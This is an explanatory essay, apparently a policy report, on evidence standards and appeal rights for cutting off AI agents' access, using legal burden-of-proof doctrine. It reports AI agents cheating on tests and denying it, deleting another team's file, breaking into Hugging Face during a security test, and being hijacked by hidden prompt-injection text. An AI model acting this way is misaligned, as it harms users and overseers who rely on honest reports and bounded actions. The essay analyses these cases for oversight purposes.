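# Evidentiary Standards and Appeal Rights for Cutting Off Access to AI Agents

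## What it means to cut off an AI agent, and who can do it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, often on a user's behalf, without approval of each step. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket to Lisbon, while a chatbot can only describe the flights. To buy the ticket, the agent needs access to things that other people control, including the model, the airline's website and the customer's card. Cutting off an agent means withdrawing some of that access. Whoever controls the access can do this in minutes, usually without anyone else's consent.

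The suspending party is whoever withdraws access, whether a model company, a platform, a security or hosting firm, or a government body. The agent provider is the company or person that builds or operates the agent and is responsible for it. Friction between the two grew in the autumn of 2026. In Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which carries a report from The Verge, users of agents from Meta, xAI, OpenAI and the start-up Instinct describe blocks at leading websites. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirm in the same article that they keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo among other banks rushing to contain unvetted agents.

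### What an agent needs in order to act

A small company might sell a travel-booking agent. A customer types that she must be in Lisbon by noon on Friday for under €300 and wants a hotel near the conference. The company's program sends this request to a model company's interface, which lets other programs call the model. The model returns a next step, such as a flight search. The program runs the search, sends back the results, and receives another step, repeating this process until it has booked the trip.

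Most agent providers use a model that another company runs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only the leading AI companies and some Chinese developers ran their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can therefore each stop many agents that they did not build.

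The agent also needs credentials, which prove to other services who is calling and with whose permission. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates two checks. A service has to recognise the agent's software, and it also has to recognise the user and record what she has allowed the agent to do. The usual credential is a token, a string of characters that a service such as the user's calendar issues once she clicks "allow". The token covers certain permissions for a certain time, and the service can withdraw it without changing her password. Many agents instead sign in as the user. South objects that nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the user's. It is also harder to cut off only the agent, because an airline that has issued a single password cannot cancel it for the agent without also cancelling it for the user.

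The traveller also has accounts with the airline and the hotel site. The airline's contract is with the traveller, and the agent provider may not be a party to it. Staufer and colleagues point out that agents that work through a web browser operate on sites whose owners may have no relationship with the developer and no way to negotiate terms. A company can therefore shut out an agent even if the agent's provider has never been its customer.

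Some controllers are less visible. Many websites sit behind a security firm that filters their traffic. One such firm, Cloudflare, now lets a site act on a single account behind a shared agent, using a scrambled code that stands for that user (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Another controller is the hosting company from which the provider commonly rents servers to run the agent's program. The customer's bank and the payment company that handles her card are also controllers, because the ticket purchase depends on them.

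For the Lisbon trip, the consequences differ a good deal with who acts:

| Who withdraws access | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | All trips for all customers, since the program receives no next step | Existing bookings; new ones only if the provider can switch to another model |
| Calendar or email service | Checking dates, filing the confirmation | Searching and booking |
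| Airline | Booking, changes and check-in with that airline | Other airlines; booking by hand, unless the airline also closes the traveller's account |
| Security firm | Visits to every site where its filter refuses the agent | Sites outside the filter |
| Hosting company | The whole agent, perhaps along with the provider's own records | Nothing, until the provider moves to another host |
| Bank or payment company | Purchases | Searching, comparing, checking in |

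A cut-off can also interrupt an agent partway through booking a trip. If the model company acts after the agent has paid for the flight but before it has found a hotel, the customer has a plane ticket but no hotel, and the agent that might have cancelled the flight is no longer running.

Users and agent providers can also stop an agent, though their controls are not always good. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, even though they ran without supervision, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A government body will often have to order one of the controllers in the table to act.

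### Four kinds of cut-off

The mildest measure is to block one action. For example, an airline can decline a purchase of forty tickets on a single card but let the agent carry on with everything else. Some browser agents already pause for the user's approval before they log in or pay, which is a natural point for such a check.

Revoking a credential disables only that credential. If the calendar service cancels the agent's token, the customer can issue a new one in a minute, provided nothing is wrong. Revocation does not necessarily imply wrongdoing. South treats it as routine, due whenever a credential is compromised or no longer needed.

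An emergency suspension goes further by temporarily closing an account, or access to a model, before anyone has heard the affected party. The promise of a later review justifies acting this quickly. Termination is meant to be permanent and carries no promise of review.

In practice, a suspension with no end date and no reviewer is hard to tell from a termination. In *Gemini API Access Restricted*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Google Cloud customer of about ten years described losing access to Gemini without clear explanation after connecting it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The customer had emailed Google and heard nothing for roughly two weeks, and wanted to know what had triggered the ban and whether any appeal existed. The post gives only the customer's side, but from what it describes, the customer could not have known whether the access had been suspended or terminated.

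A standing ban differs from all of these. It covers a whole class of agents and involves no accusation against any particular one, so a provider can dispute the policy but has no finding about its own conduct to rebut. In November 2026, United Airlines barred unauthorised agents from booking flights, checking passengers in or changing their accounts, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). The airline cited security risks and a possible breach of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). An emergency suspension for harm, by contrast, rests on a claim about a particular agent, and that claim may be false.

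### Who stands to gain and lose

The agent provider has the most concentrated stake. If it depends on one model company, a single decision there can halt all its sales.

When an AI agent is cut off, its users lose a service, and sometimes more. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that after Google restricted OpenClaw users in February 2026, some complained that they had lost their Google accounts. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent, because the agent exercises that person's entitlement and claims none of its own. Yet existing law and terms of service leave platforms "practically unlimited discretion" to refuse.

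Platforms can answer that they accept two legal uncertainties when they admit agents. Melcher, Culp and Harned explain in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, a law firm's guide for developers, that an agent may fail to bind its user to a site's terms, and that it remains unclear who pays when an agent does damage. The argument from delegation establishes that the traveller may send someone in her place, but not who covers the loss if that person books the wrong hotel for three hundred people.

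The people the agent may harm, such as the owner of a stolen card, gain most from a quick cut-off. They often have no contract with the agent provider or the suspending party, and an appeal between those two can easily finish without involving them.

The suspending party wants to protect its systems, its customers and itself. Its incentives favor suspension because a harmful agent left running causes it trouble directly, while much of the loss from a wrongful suspension falls on others. Rivals may also gain from a suspension. A competing travel service picks up the stranded customers whether or not the agent did anything wrong, and in some disputes the suspending party is itself the rival.

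### Harm and commerce

A company may suspend an AI agent for harm, on a claim that the agent has injured somebody or is about to, for example through fraud or data theft. It may also suspend an agent for commercial reasons, to protect its own income or its hold on its customers. The best-known case of 2026 shows how hard it is to apply this distinction.

On 20 September Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's AI agent, from shopping in its store. According to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026), Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see login details or card numbers. Amazon's objections are claims about harm, but Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, placed the block in a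 wider fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents do the buying. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* also presents outside shopping agents as a threat to Amazon's dominance in online retail.

Both readings can be true at once, which is the main reason people confuse the two kinds of suspension. Software that handles passwords and hides what it is poses a security risk, but a competitor would also use such software to get between a shop and its customers. The same entry in Amazon's logs would support either account. The contract makes the two harder to distinguish, because Amazon's notice to Muse users cited a breach of its Conditions of Use, and a clause against unauthorised agents applies without any showing of injury. Amazon did not need a judge to block Muse, and it did so even though a federal appeals court had lifted an injunction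 keeping Perplexity's agent out of the Amazon store less than seven weeks earlier (WSGR Data Advisor, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

Word choice can also blur the line. When Google restricted the OpenClaw users in February, it cited "malicious" usage of Antigravity, its AI coding platform. By Google's own account, the users had drawn large amounts of Gemini's output through outside tools, which overwhelmed the service for other customers. Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third party tools* reports that Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, wrote that the company had to "quickly shut off access" and acknowledged that some of these users may not have known they were breaking a rule. Although other customers were hurt, the dispute was about how much use a subscription buys, and "malicious"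 is a strong word for people who may have misread the terms.

One rough test is whether the suspending party would cut off its own agent, or a partner's, for the same conduct. This helps show whether the suspension is meant to prevent harm or to protect commercial interests, but it does not settle every case, because a party may spare a partner's agent for either reason. Meta, for example, has agreements that let Muse shop at Walmart, Gap and Best Buy. Such an agreement may bring in revenue, or it may remove the hazard by requiring the agent to identify itself. The motive matters because only preventing harm justifies acting quickly. A theft in progress cannot wait for a hearing, but a dispute over fees or customers usually can, since money can repair most of the loss later.

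### Error, proof and speed

A suspending party can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless agent, app or account treated as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful one left running. Google admitted to a false positive in November 2026, when it called its suspension of a developer's account "a mistake on our part", as Sharma (2026) reported in *A Google account ban just went viral*.

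How often each error occurs depends partly on the standard of proof, which is how probable a fact must be before a decision-maker may act on it. A parent may keep a child home from school on a suspicion of fever, but a surgeon needs much stronger evidence before operating. The burden of proof decides which side loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. If the evidence is unclear, the travel agent regains access when the airline must show that it is harmful, but stays cut off when the provider must show that it is harmless.

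Evidence is usually unclear in the first few minutes. If an agent buys forty tickets on one card, the card may be stolen, or the cardholder may be organizing a school trip. A call to the cardholder would probably settle it, but the agent can buy forty more tickets before the cardholder answers. A hearing with both sides present takes far longer.

Suppose the agent makes one booking a minute and a review takes two weeks, about as long as the Gemini user had already waited for a reply. The agent would make 20,160 bookings in that time. If it is fraudulent and keeps its access during the review, all of them may be fraudulent. If it is honest and loses its access at the start, its provider loses all those sales but still has to pay wages and server bills. A small firm may go out of business before the review ends. If it survives, a reversal restores its access but does not bring back customers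 who have found another way to book.

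## What the evidence against an agent can show

When an agent buys forty tickets on one card, as in the earlier example, the airline may have an automated alarm and a log entry within a minute, and may get an angry call from the cardholder an hour later. The alarm shows that the purchase looked unusual. The log shows that somebody with the traveller's credentials made it, and the call suggests that the cardholder never wanted it. The airline still does not know whether the agent misread a request, its provider built it badly, or a thief was using the account.

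### Flags, logs and complaints

An automated flag means that some activity matches a pattern. Websites chose many of their patterns to separate software from people, which is a different task from separating harmful software from harmless. Pattison and colleagues list the usual signals: the name that a browser reports for itself, the reputation of its network address, traces of a browser running without a screen, and a pace of requests that no person could keep up. An honest travel agent on a rented server may trip all of them, while a dishonest one that works inside the user's own browser may trip none. Comet, an agent from the AI search company Perplexity, appears to fetch pages from the user's own computer, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, so a website sees a home address and a Chrome label. (TollBit serves publishers, who have an interest in detecting such visits.)

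A log is better evidence that something happened, and when, than of who did it, because visitors often supply their own names. Known Agents' *What is PerplexityBot?* points out that a log entry for "PerplexityBot" is not proof, since any bot can claim that name. A visitor can sign its requests with a cryptographic key, which stops others from using its name. But the key may belong to a service with many customers, such as Cloudflare's Browser Run. Cloudflare notes in its public directory of bots that end users can control the service. A valid Browser Run signature on the forty-ticket purchase would lead the airline to Cloudflare, which would still have to work out which customer gave the order.

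The airline's log also doesn't record what the traveller allowed the agent to do. If she typed "book the whole class", that instruction is in the provider's records. The party under suspicion therefore often holds the evidence that would clear it, and in an emergency suspension nobody has yet asked for that evidence.

Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for other evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. An admission would need checking too, because models make things up.

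Complaints can reveal problems a platform cannot see, such as a charge the cardholder never approved, but they are unverified and come only from people who take the trouble to complain. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, labelled "Reports, not verified events". It rates about 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A platform cannot calculate a rate of misbehaviour from those figures, because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

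### Tests and confirmed damage

In a controlled test, an investigator sets up a situation and watches what the agent does. This removes much of the doubt about who acted and on what instructions. But the agent may behave differently outside the test, and the result depends on what the investigator counts as misconduct.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Earlier audits by NIST, the US standards institute, and the Meerkat study found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the Cybench benchmark and 3.4% of successful runs, respectively. The NIST figure is lower partly because it is a share of all logs, not just successes. The other two figures are both shares of successes, so the difference between them must come from the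 models, the tasks or how hard the auditors looked. A provider that loses access over a test result therefore has good reason to ask what counted as a violation.

Confirmed damage is the best evidence that harm occurred. If a bank statement shows charges for forty unwanted tickets, the cardholder has plainly lost money. This evidence comes too late to prevent that loss, though it may help prevent the next one, and it does not show what caused the loss.

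### Why most flagged agents can be harmless

Early in an incident, a flag may be the platform's only evidence. Most flags from an accurate detector can still be wrong if the base rate, the share of monitored agents that are harmful, is low.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 agents, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. It therefore flags 950 harmful agents and 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8.7% of its flags are correct. If the platform suspended every flagged agent, it would cut off more than ten harmless agents for each harmful one.

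A second check on the flagged agents can help a lot. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful agents that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent of the detector's, about 81% of the agents that fail both checks are harmful. But the two checks may share a weakness, such as treating a rented server as suspicious. If the second check repeats half of the detector's false alarms as a result, only about 15% of the agents that fail both are harmful.

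| Evidence | Harmful agents flagged | Harmless agents flagged | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Detector and an independent second check | 855 | about 200 | about 81% |
| Detector and a second check that repeats half its false alarms | 855 | 4,995 | about 15% |

The same calculation can be done in odds. The odds that an agent is harmful start at 1 to 999. A flag multiplies them by 95, which is the detector's 95% success rate divided by its 1% false-alarm rate. A second flag from an independent check multiplies them by a further 45 (90% divided by 2%), giving 4,275 to 999. If the second check instead repeats half of the first's false alarms, its flag multiplies them by only 1.8 (90% divided by 50%). A platform that buys two detectors built on the same list of suspicious addresses does not get two independent checks, because both are likely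 to raise many of the same false alarms.

Even a good second check clears 95 harmful agents that the detector had caught, so 145 keep running instead of 50. Whether 81%, or even 8.7%, is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

These results also depend on the base rate, which a platform may not know. With the same detector, 49% of flagged agents are harmful if the base rate is one in a hundred, but only about 1% are if it is one in ten thousand. A platform could estimate its own rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of agents, including those without flags. It can also apply the detector to a group with a higher base rate, such as agents that banks report for fraud. If one in ten of those agents is harmful, 91% of those the detector flags are harmful, provided that the banks and the detector did not rely on the same clue.

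### Tracing an act to its source

Attribution, which means establishing which agent, operator or user caused an observed act, can come well after the evidence of harm. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had found unauthorised access to some internal data and several credentials, but it did not know which model had driven the agent. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it could not say whether the model was a hosted one or one that anybody can download. If the attacker had been running a downloaded copy, no model company could have cut off access to it.

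The agent's owner became known on 21 July. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that OpenAI investigated and found that the agent was its own, running in a security test. In the five days before that, Hugging Face could defend its systems without knowing whose agent it faced, but it could not have identified an account to close. A model company that suspended the customer it most suspected during that time would have cut off the wrong party, because the agent did not belong to a customer.

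Stolen credentials cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a thief copies the token that lets the travel agent read a customer's calendar, the token is still valid, so the calendar service attributes the thief's requests to the agent. If the provider's records show no step by the agent at the time of a suspicious request, somebody else probably used the token. Network addresses are weak corroboration, since many users of a company network or cloud service can share one address. Pattison and colleagues also mention bad actors who impersonate users through residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary home connections.

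When an outsider plants instructions for an agent to follow, the accused agent did perform the act, but the outsider caused it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a hotel page might contain hidden text telling any agent that reads it to send the traveller's card details to another address. The logs would correctly show the agent sending the details, although neither the traveller nor the provider wanted that. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Such attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. A hijacked agent is dangerous while the hijack lasts, so the case for stopping it quickly may be as strong as for a fraudulent one. The case for terminating its provider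 is weaker, unless the provider ignored a known weakness.

A complaint may also be malicious. A rival travel company could open an account, tell the agent to buy forty tickets, and report the purchase as fraud. Every log entry would be genuine, so the airline would have to find out who gave the instruction and whether the complainant had something to gain. Fifty complaints add little evidence if one person wrote them all, just as a second detector adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

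Sometimes no single party causes a failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns of failures that arise between agents and that no single organisation's controls can address. If a travel agent and a hotel's pricing agent each follow their own rules and together run up an absurd bill, suspending either would stop the loss but would not show which was at fault.

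### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of secretly reading websites whose owners had barred it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with someone else. The dispute is about who read the sites, and the evidence is stronger for one part of the accusation than for another.

*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, starts from complaints by Cloudflare's customers that Perplexity was still getting their content. These customers had already used robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors what they may read, to refuse permission to Perplexity's crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for it. They had also blocked both of the crawlers that Perplexity declares.

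Cloudflare checked that the blocks worked and then bought several new domains. No search engine had indexed them and nobody could have found them through links, so Perplexity was unlikely to have found their contents elsewhere. Cloudflare barred all automated visitors from the new sites and asked Perplexity what was on them, and Perplexity gave detailed answers.

Cloudflare also observed that after it blocked the declared crawler, a visitor labelled as Chrome on a Mac tried to fetch the content from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked this visitor too, Perplexity's answers became less specific, which is good evidence that the visitor had been supplying information for them. ChatGPT stopped when the site told it to in the same test, which shows that an AI assistant could pass.

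Cloudflare's accusation also covered traffic outside the test sites. The company counted 20–25 million daily requests from Perplexity's declared agent and attributed another 3–6 million to the disguised one, across tens of thousands of domains. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the disguised traffic.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) attributes the 3–6 million requests to BrowserBase, a separate company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for under 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5% of the disputed traffic. It said that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and declined to answer questions. It also argued that fetching a page when a user asks about it is different from crawling.

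The explanation is plausible for the traffic figures. TollBit describes Browserbase as a service that lets AI developers' agents visit websites while looking like ordinary human traffic, so a pattern that matched one customer's agent could easily match another's. Corral and colleagues write only that they identified the crawler through machine learning and network signals, which is not enough detail for an outsider to check the identification.

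But Perplexity's reply does not mention the test domains, and other companies' traffic would not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on them. Both sides could be partly right if Perplexity used a disguised browser for a small number of requests, including those to the test sites, and Cloudflare counted other companies' requests as Perplexity's. Cloudflare could investigate this by serving each visitor a slightly different page and checking which version appeared in Perplexity's answers. The test is decent evidence for removing Perplexity from a list of bots that identify themselves honestly, but the evidence for millions of evasive requests is much weaker.

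### What one bad act shows

Even when an agent certainly committed a bad act, that one act may reveal little about it if its behaviour varies between runs. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success across repeated trials. The same distinction applies to misconduct. A single theft shows that an agent can steal, but finding out how often it steals requires repeated trials.

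Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating here includes fooling the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

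The table gives some of the rates and each model's calculated chance of cheating at least once in a longer series of runs. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios, but everyday bookings are probably less tempting.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 10 runs | At least one cheat in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
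| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even the model that cheated least would more likely than not cheat at least once in 100 such runs. If one bad act were enough to justify cutting off an agent, every heavily used agent would eventually be cut off.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the cheating was found. If an investigator picks one run at random, finding cheating is about 78 times as likely with Gemini 3.8 Flash as with GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is strong evidence of a bad system. If a platform instead searches 1,000 runs after a complaint and finds a run with cheating, that barely distinguishes the two models, because both would almost certainly have cheated at least once. The number of runs with cheating would distinguish them easily,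 but a party that suspends an agent and reports only its worst run omits that number.

An average of 8.0% could also mean either that an agent cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario or that it cheats every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest. Cheating confined to two scenarios is easier to block. Gray Swan's estimates are also uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which makes its rank against Gemini 4 Neon less certain than it appears in the table, but not its rank against Grok 4.7.

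An agent can misbehave rarely and still be dangerous, for example if it empties a bank account once in 1,000 runs. A period without faults after a serious incident also does not prove much about whether the agent has been fixed. An agent that still misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a fault.

### From one agent to a whole class

Evidence against an agent may apply to one instance (a single running copy with its own user, instructions and credentials), to everything one provider runs, or to a whole class, such as all agents built on the same model. How far it applies depends on what caused the agent's behavior. A stolen token is not evidence about the provider's other customers, but a bug in the booking program affects all of them because every instance runs the same code. If the model tends to cheat, other providers' agents that use it may cheat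 too, and most providers rely on models from the same few companies.

A model's test score is only indirect evidence about an agent built on it. Kouremetis found that stricter instructions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. A provider's own instructions can therefore make its agent cheat much more or much less than the model does on average, and a platform would have to test the finished agent to know how often it cheats.

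The developer of an agent's model is an even rougher guide, and a platform that relied on it would treat very different systems alike. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of Gray Swan's runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5.

Evidence about a class of agents can properly be used to set the starting odds in a particular case. If agents of some kind often turn out to be harmful, a flag on one of them deserves more weight. But a high rate of harm among similar agents cannot establish, for example, that this one bought forty tickets without permission. That requires evidence about this agent, such as a flag, a log or a complaint.

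The opposite mistake is to blame every provider for what one did. Pattison and colleagues describe how critics denounced all automated traffic as malicious after early agents such as PerplexityBot ignored websites' rules and hid the signs that would have let sites block them. But in Cloudflare's own test, ChatGPT stopped at the same barriers.

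## How strong the evidence must be

To decide whether to cut off an agent, an airline needs to know the chance of fraud, how much a thief could take before anyone looks further, and how much an honest provider would lose. If a thief could take a lot and an honest provider would lose little, a 30% chance of fraud is enough to justify cutting off the agent.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the agent is harmful, given the evidence so far. H is the harm that a suspension averts if the agent is harmful, and C is the loss that a suspension causes if the agent is harmless. Leaving the agent running has an expected error cost of pH, and suspending it has an expected error cost of (1 − p)C. Suspension is the cheaper choice when

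pH > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(H + C) > C, and dividing by H + C gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose an agent may be charging stolen cards. Suspending it would save cardholders $900,000 if it is, but would cost its provider and customers $100,000 if it is honest. The threshold is 100,000 / (100,000 + 900,000), or 10%. Of every ten agents suspended on evidence that just meets this threshold, nine would be harmless. Those nine suspensions would cost providers and customers $900,000 in total, and the tenth would save cardholders the same amount.

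Now suppose the worst suspicion is that the agent adds seat fees nobody asked for, and a suspension would save travellers $20,000. C is still $100,000, so the threshold rises to 100,000 / 120,000, or about 83%. At that level, five of every six suspensions would save $20,000 each and the sixth would cost $100,000. The hypothetical detector whose flags were right 8.7% of the time falls just short of the first threshold. Two independent checks, at about 81%, easily pass the first threshold but fall just short of the 83% threshold.

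H covers only the harm that the suspension would prevent. If an agent stole $2 million last week, that theft is evidence about p but isn't part of H, because a suspension can no longer prevent it. If a thief can open a new account in ten minutes, H is only the amount the thief would steal in ten minutes. A badly built agent may also do some good, such as booking trips correctly while it overcharges for seats, and that good is subtracted from H.

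The probability has to cover the whole accusation. If the airline is 90% sure that the forty tickets were unauthorised and 90% sure that this agent bought them, it is only 81% sure of both, assuming the two doubts are unrelated. Trial lawyers call this problem the conjunction paradox, because a plaintiff who proves each of two independent points to 70% has only a 49% chance of being right about both. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, removes the paradox by reading the ordinary civil standard as a ratio of probabilities instead of a fixed 50% line. That may be the better reading for trials, but an airline estimating its losses still needs the 81% figure, because a suspension prevents no losses if either half of the accusation is false.

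### Legal standards as probabilities

Courts express standards of proof in words and choose among them by weighing much the same things as H and C. In the 1970s Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous, and his lawyers argued that the state should have to meet the standard of proof used in criminal trials. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof serves to allocate the risk of error between the two sides.

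In a civil dispute over money, the parties share that risk about equally, so the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, or proof that the claim is more likely true than false. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of the risk by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. For commitment, the Court chose a standard between the two, "clear and convincing" evidence. It thought preponderance too weak because a person wrongly confined loses much more than the state does. But it also thought psychiatrists could seldom be certain enough to meet the criminal standard, so requiring it would leave people who needed treatment without it. In the formula, C was larger than H, but by less than in a criminal trial.

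Two surveys asked American judges to express standards of proof as percentages. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, reports answers from 195 federal judges. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports answers from 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a questionnaire at training conferences. The last column of the table uses the threshold formula in reverse to find the ratio of H to C at which each standard would be the right one.

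| Standard | Typical use | 1982 average | 2016 average | Right standard when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief police stop | 29.6% | 42.1% | H is 1.4 to 2.4 times C |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 44.5% | 49.7% | H is about equal to C, or slightly larger |
| Preponderance | Ordinary civil case | 55.3% | 54.4% | C is about 1.2 times H |
| Clear and convincing | Commitment, ending parental rights | 75.0% | 73.4% | C is about 3 times H |
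| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.3% | 90.1% | C is about 9 times H |

The 83% threshold for the seat fees falls between the two strictest standards, and the 10% threshold for the stolen cards is well below the weakest. A platform that promised to suspend only on reasonable suspicion, as these judges understand it, would have to leave an agent running when the chance of fraud was 25%, even though the expected harm of $225,000 would be three times the $75,000 expected cost of suspending it.

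The phrases are also least precise at the bottom of the scale, where emergency decisions fall. The 2016 answers had a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points for reasonable suspicion and 16.6 for probable cause, compared with 5.4 for preponderance. The Supreme Court has declined to put a figure on probable cause. Numbers may work better than words as instructions. In mock trials described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, rewording the definition of a standard did not change verdicts, but raising a stated figure from 51% to 71% to 91% produced more acquittals. A platform that wants its reviewers to act at 10% should therefore probably give them that figure instead of relying on the phrase "credible evidence of harm".

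Many judges dislike such percentages. One told McCauliff that a percentage is only the "multiplier", and that a judge does not know what the "multiplicand" should be. The verbal standards leave out the multiplicand too, since a judge who applies the preponderance standard asks how likely the claim is without having to multiply that likelihood by the size of the harm.

### The same rule for injunctions

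Judges weigh the harms when they decide on a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party until trial. They have to decide on incomplete evidence, much like a party suspending an agent's access. In June 1985 Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, announced that its contract with its exclusive American distributor, American Hospital Supply, was over, and telegraphed the distributor's dealers to say so. American Hospital Supply sued, and a judge ordered the manufacturer to respect the contract until the trial and to tell the dealers that the distributor was still authorised.

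The manufacturer appealed. Judge Richard Posner's opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986) reduced the question to a formula. A judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The condition can be rearranged as P > Hd / (Hd + Hp), which is the same formula as the suspension threshold. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning should get the injunction if Hp is more than 1.5 times Hd. Lawyers call this the Leubsdorf–Posner rule, because John Leubsdorf had argued for weighing the same factors in a 1978 article.

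Posner counted only irreparable harm, since a court can order payment for the rest after the trial. The same restriction makes sense for agents. If the bank will refund a fraudulent charge within a week, the cardholder's permanent loss is small, although the bank or the shop may still lose money. But if a provider closes during its suspension, winning an appeal will not restore what it lost. The stapler manufacturer was in a similar position. It was already in financial trouble and filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction.

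The opinion also allows for harm to outsiders, which a judge adds to whichever side it falls on. For a travel agent, harm to stranded travellers would be added to C and harm to cardholders to H. The important difference is that the judge who applied the formula had nothing to gain from either result, whereas an airline that imposes an emergency suspension on an agent is deciding a dispute to which it is a party.

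### Stronger evidence for each extension

H and C both change during a suspension. On the first day, a thief may hold thousands of working card numbers. After a week the banks have cancelled most of them, so another day of suspension prevents much less fraud. An honest provider's customers may wait out one day without their travel agent but look for another agent after several days.

Each day can therefore be a new decision, with H and C covering only the next 24 hours. Suppose the first day's suspension prevents $990,000 in losses if the agent is harmful and costs $10,000 if it is harmless. The threshold is 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1%. By the tenth day, both figures are $50,000, so the threshold is 50%. The table shows some of the days between, assuming that each figure changes by a constant amount per day.

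| Day | Harm averted by that day's suspension | Cost if the agent is harmless | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $10,000 | 1.0% |
| 4 | $677,000 | $23,000 | 3.3% |
| 6 | $468,000 | $32,000 | 6.4% |
| 7 | $363,000 | $37,000 | 9.2% |
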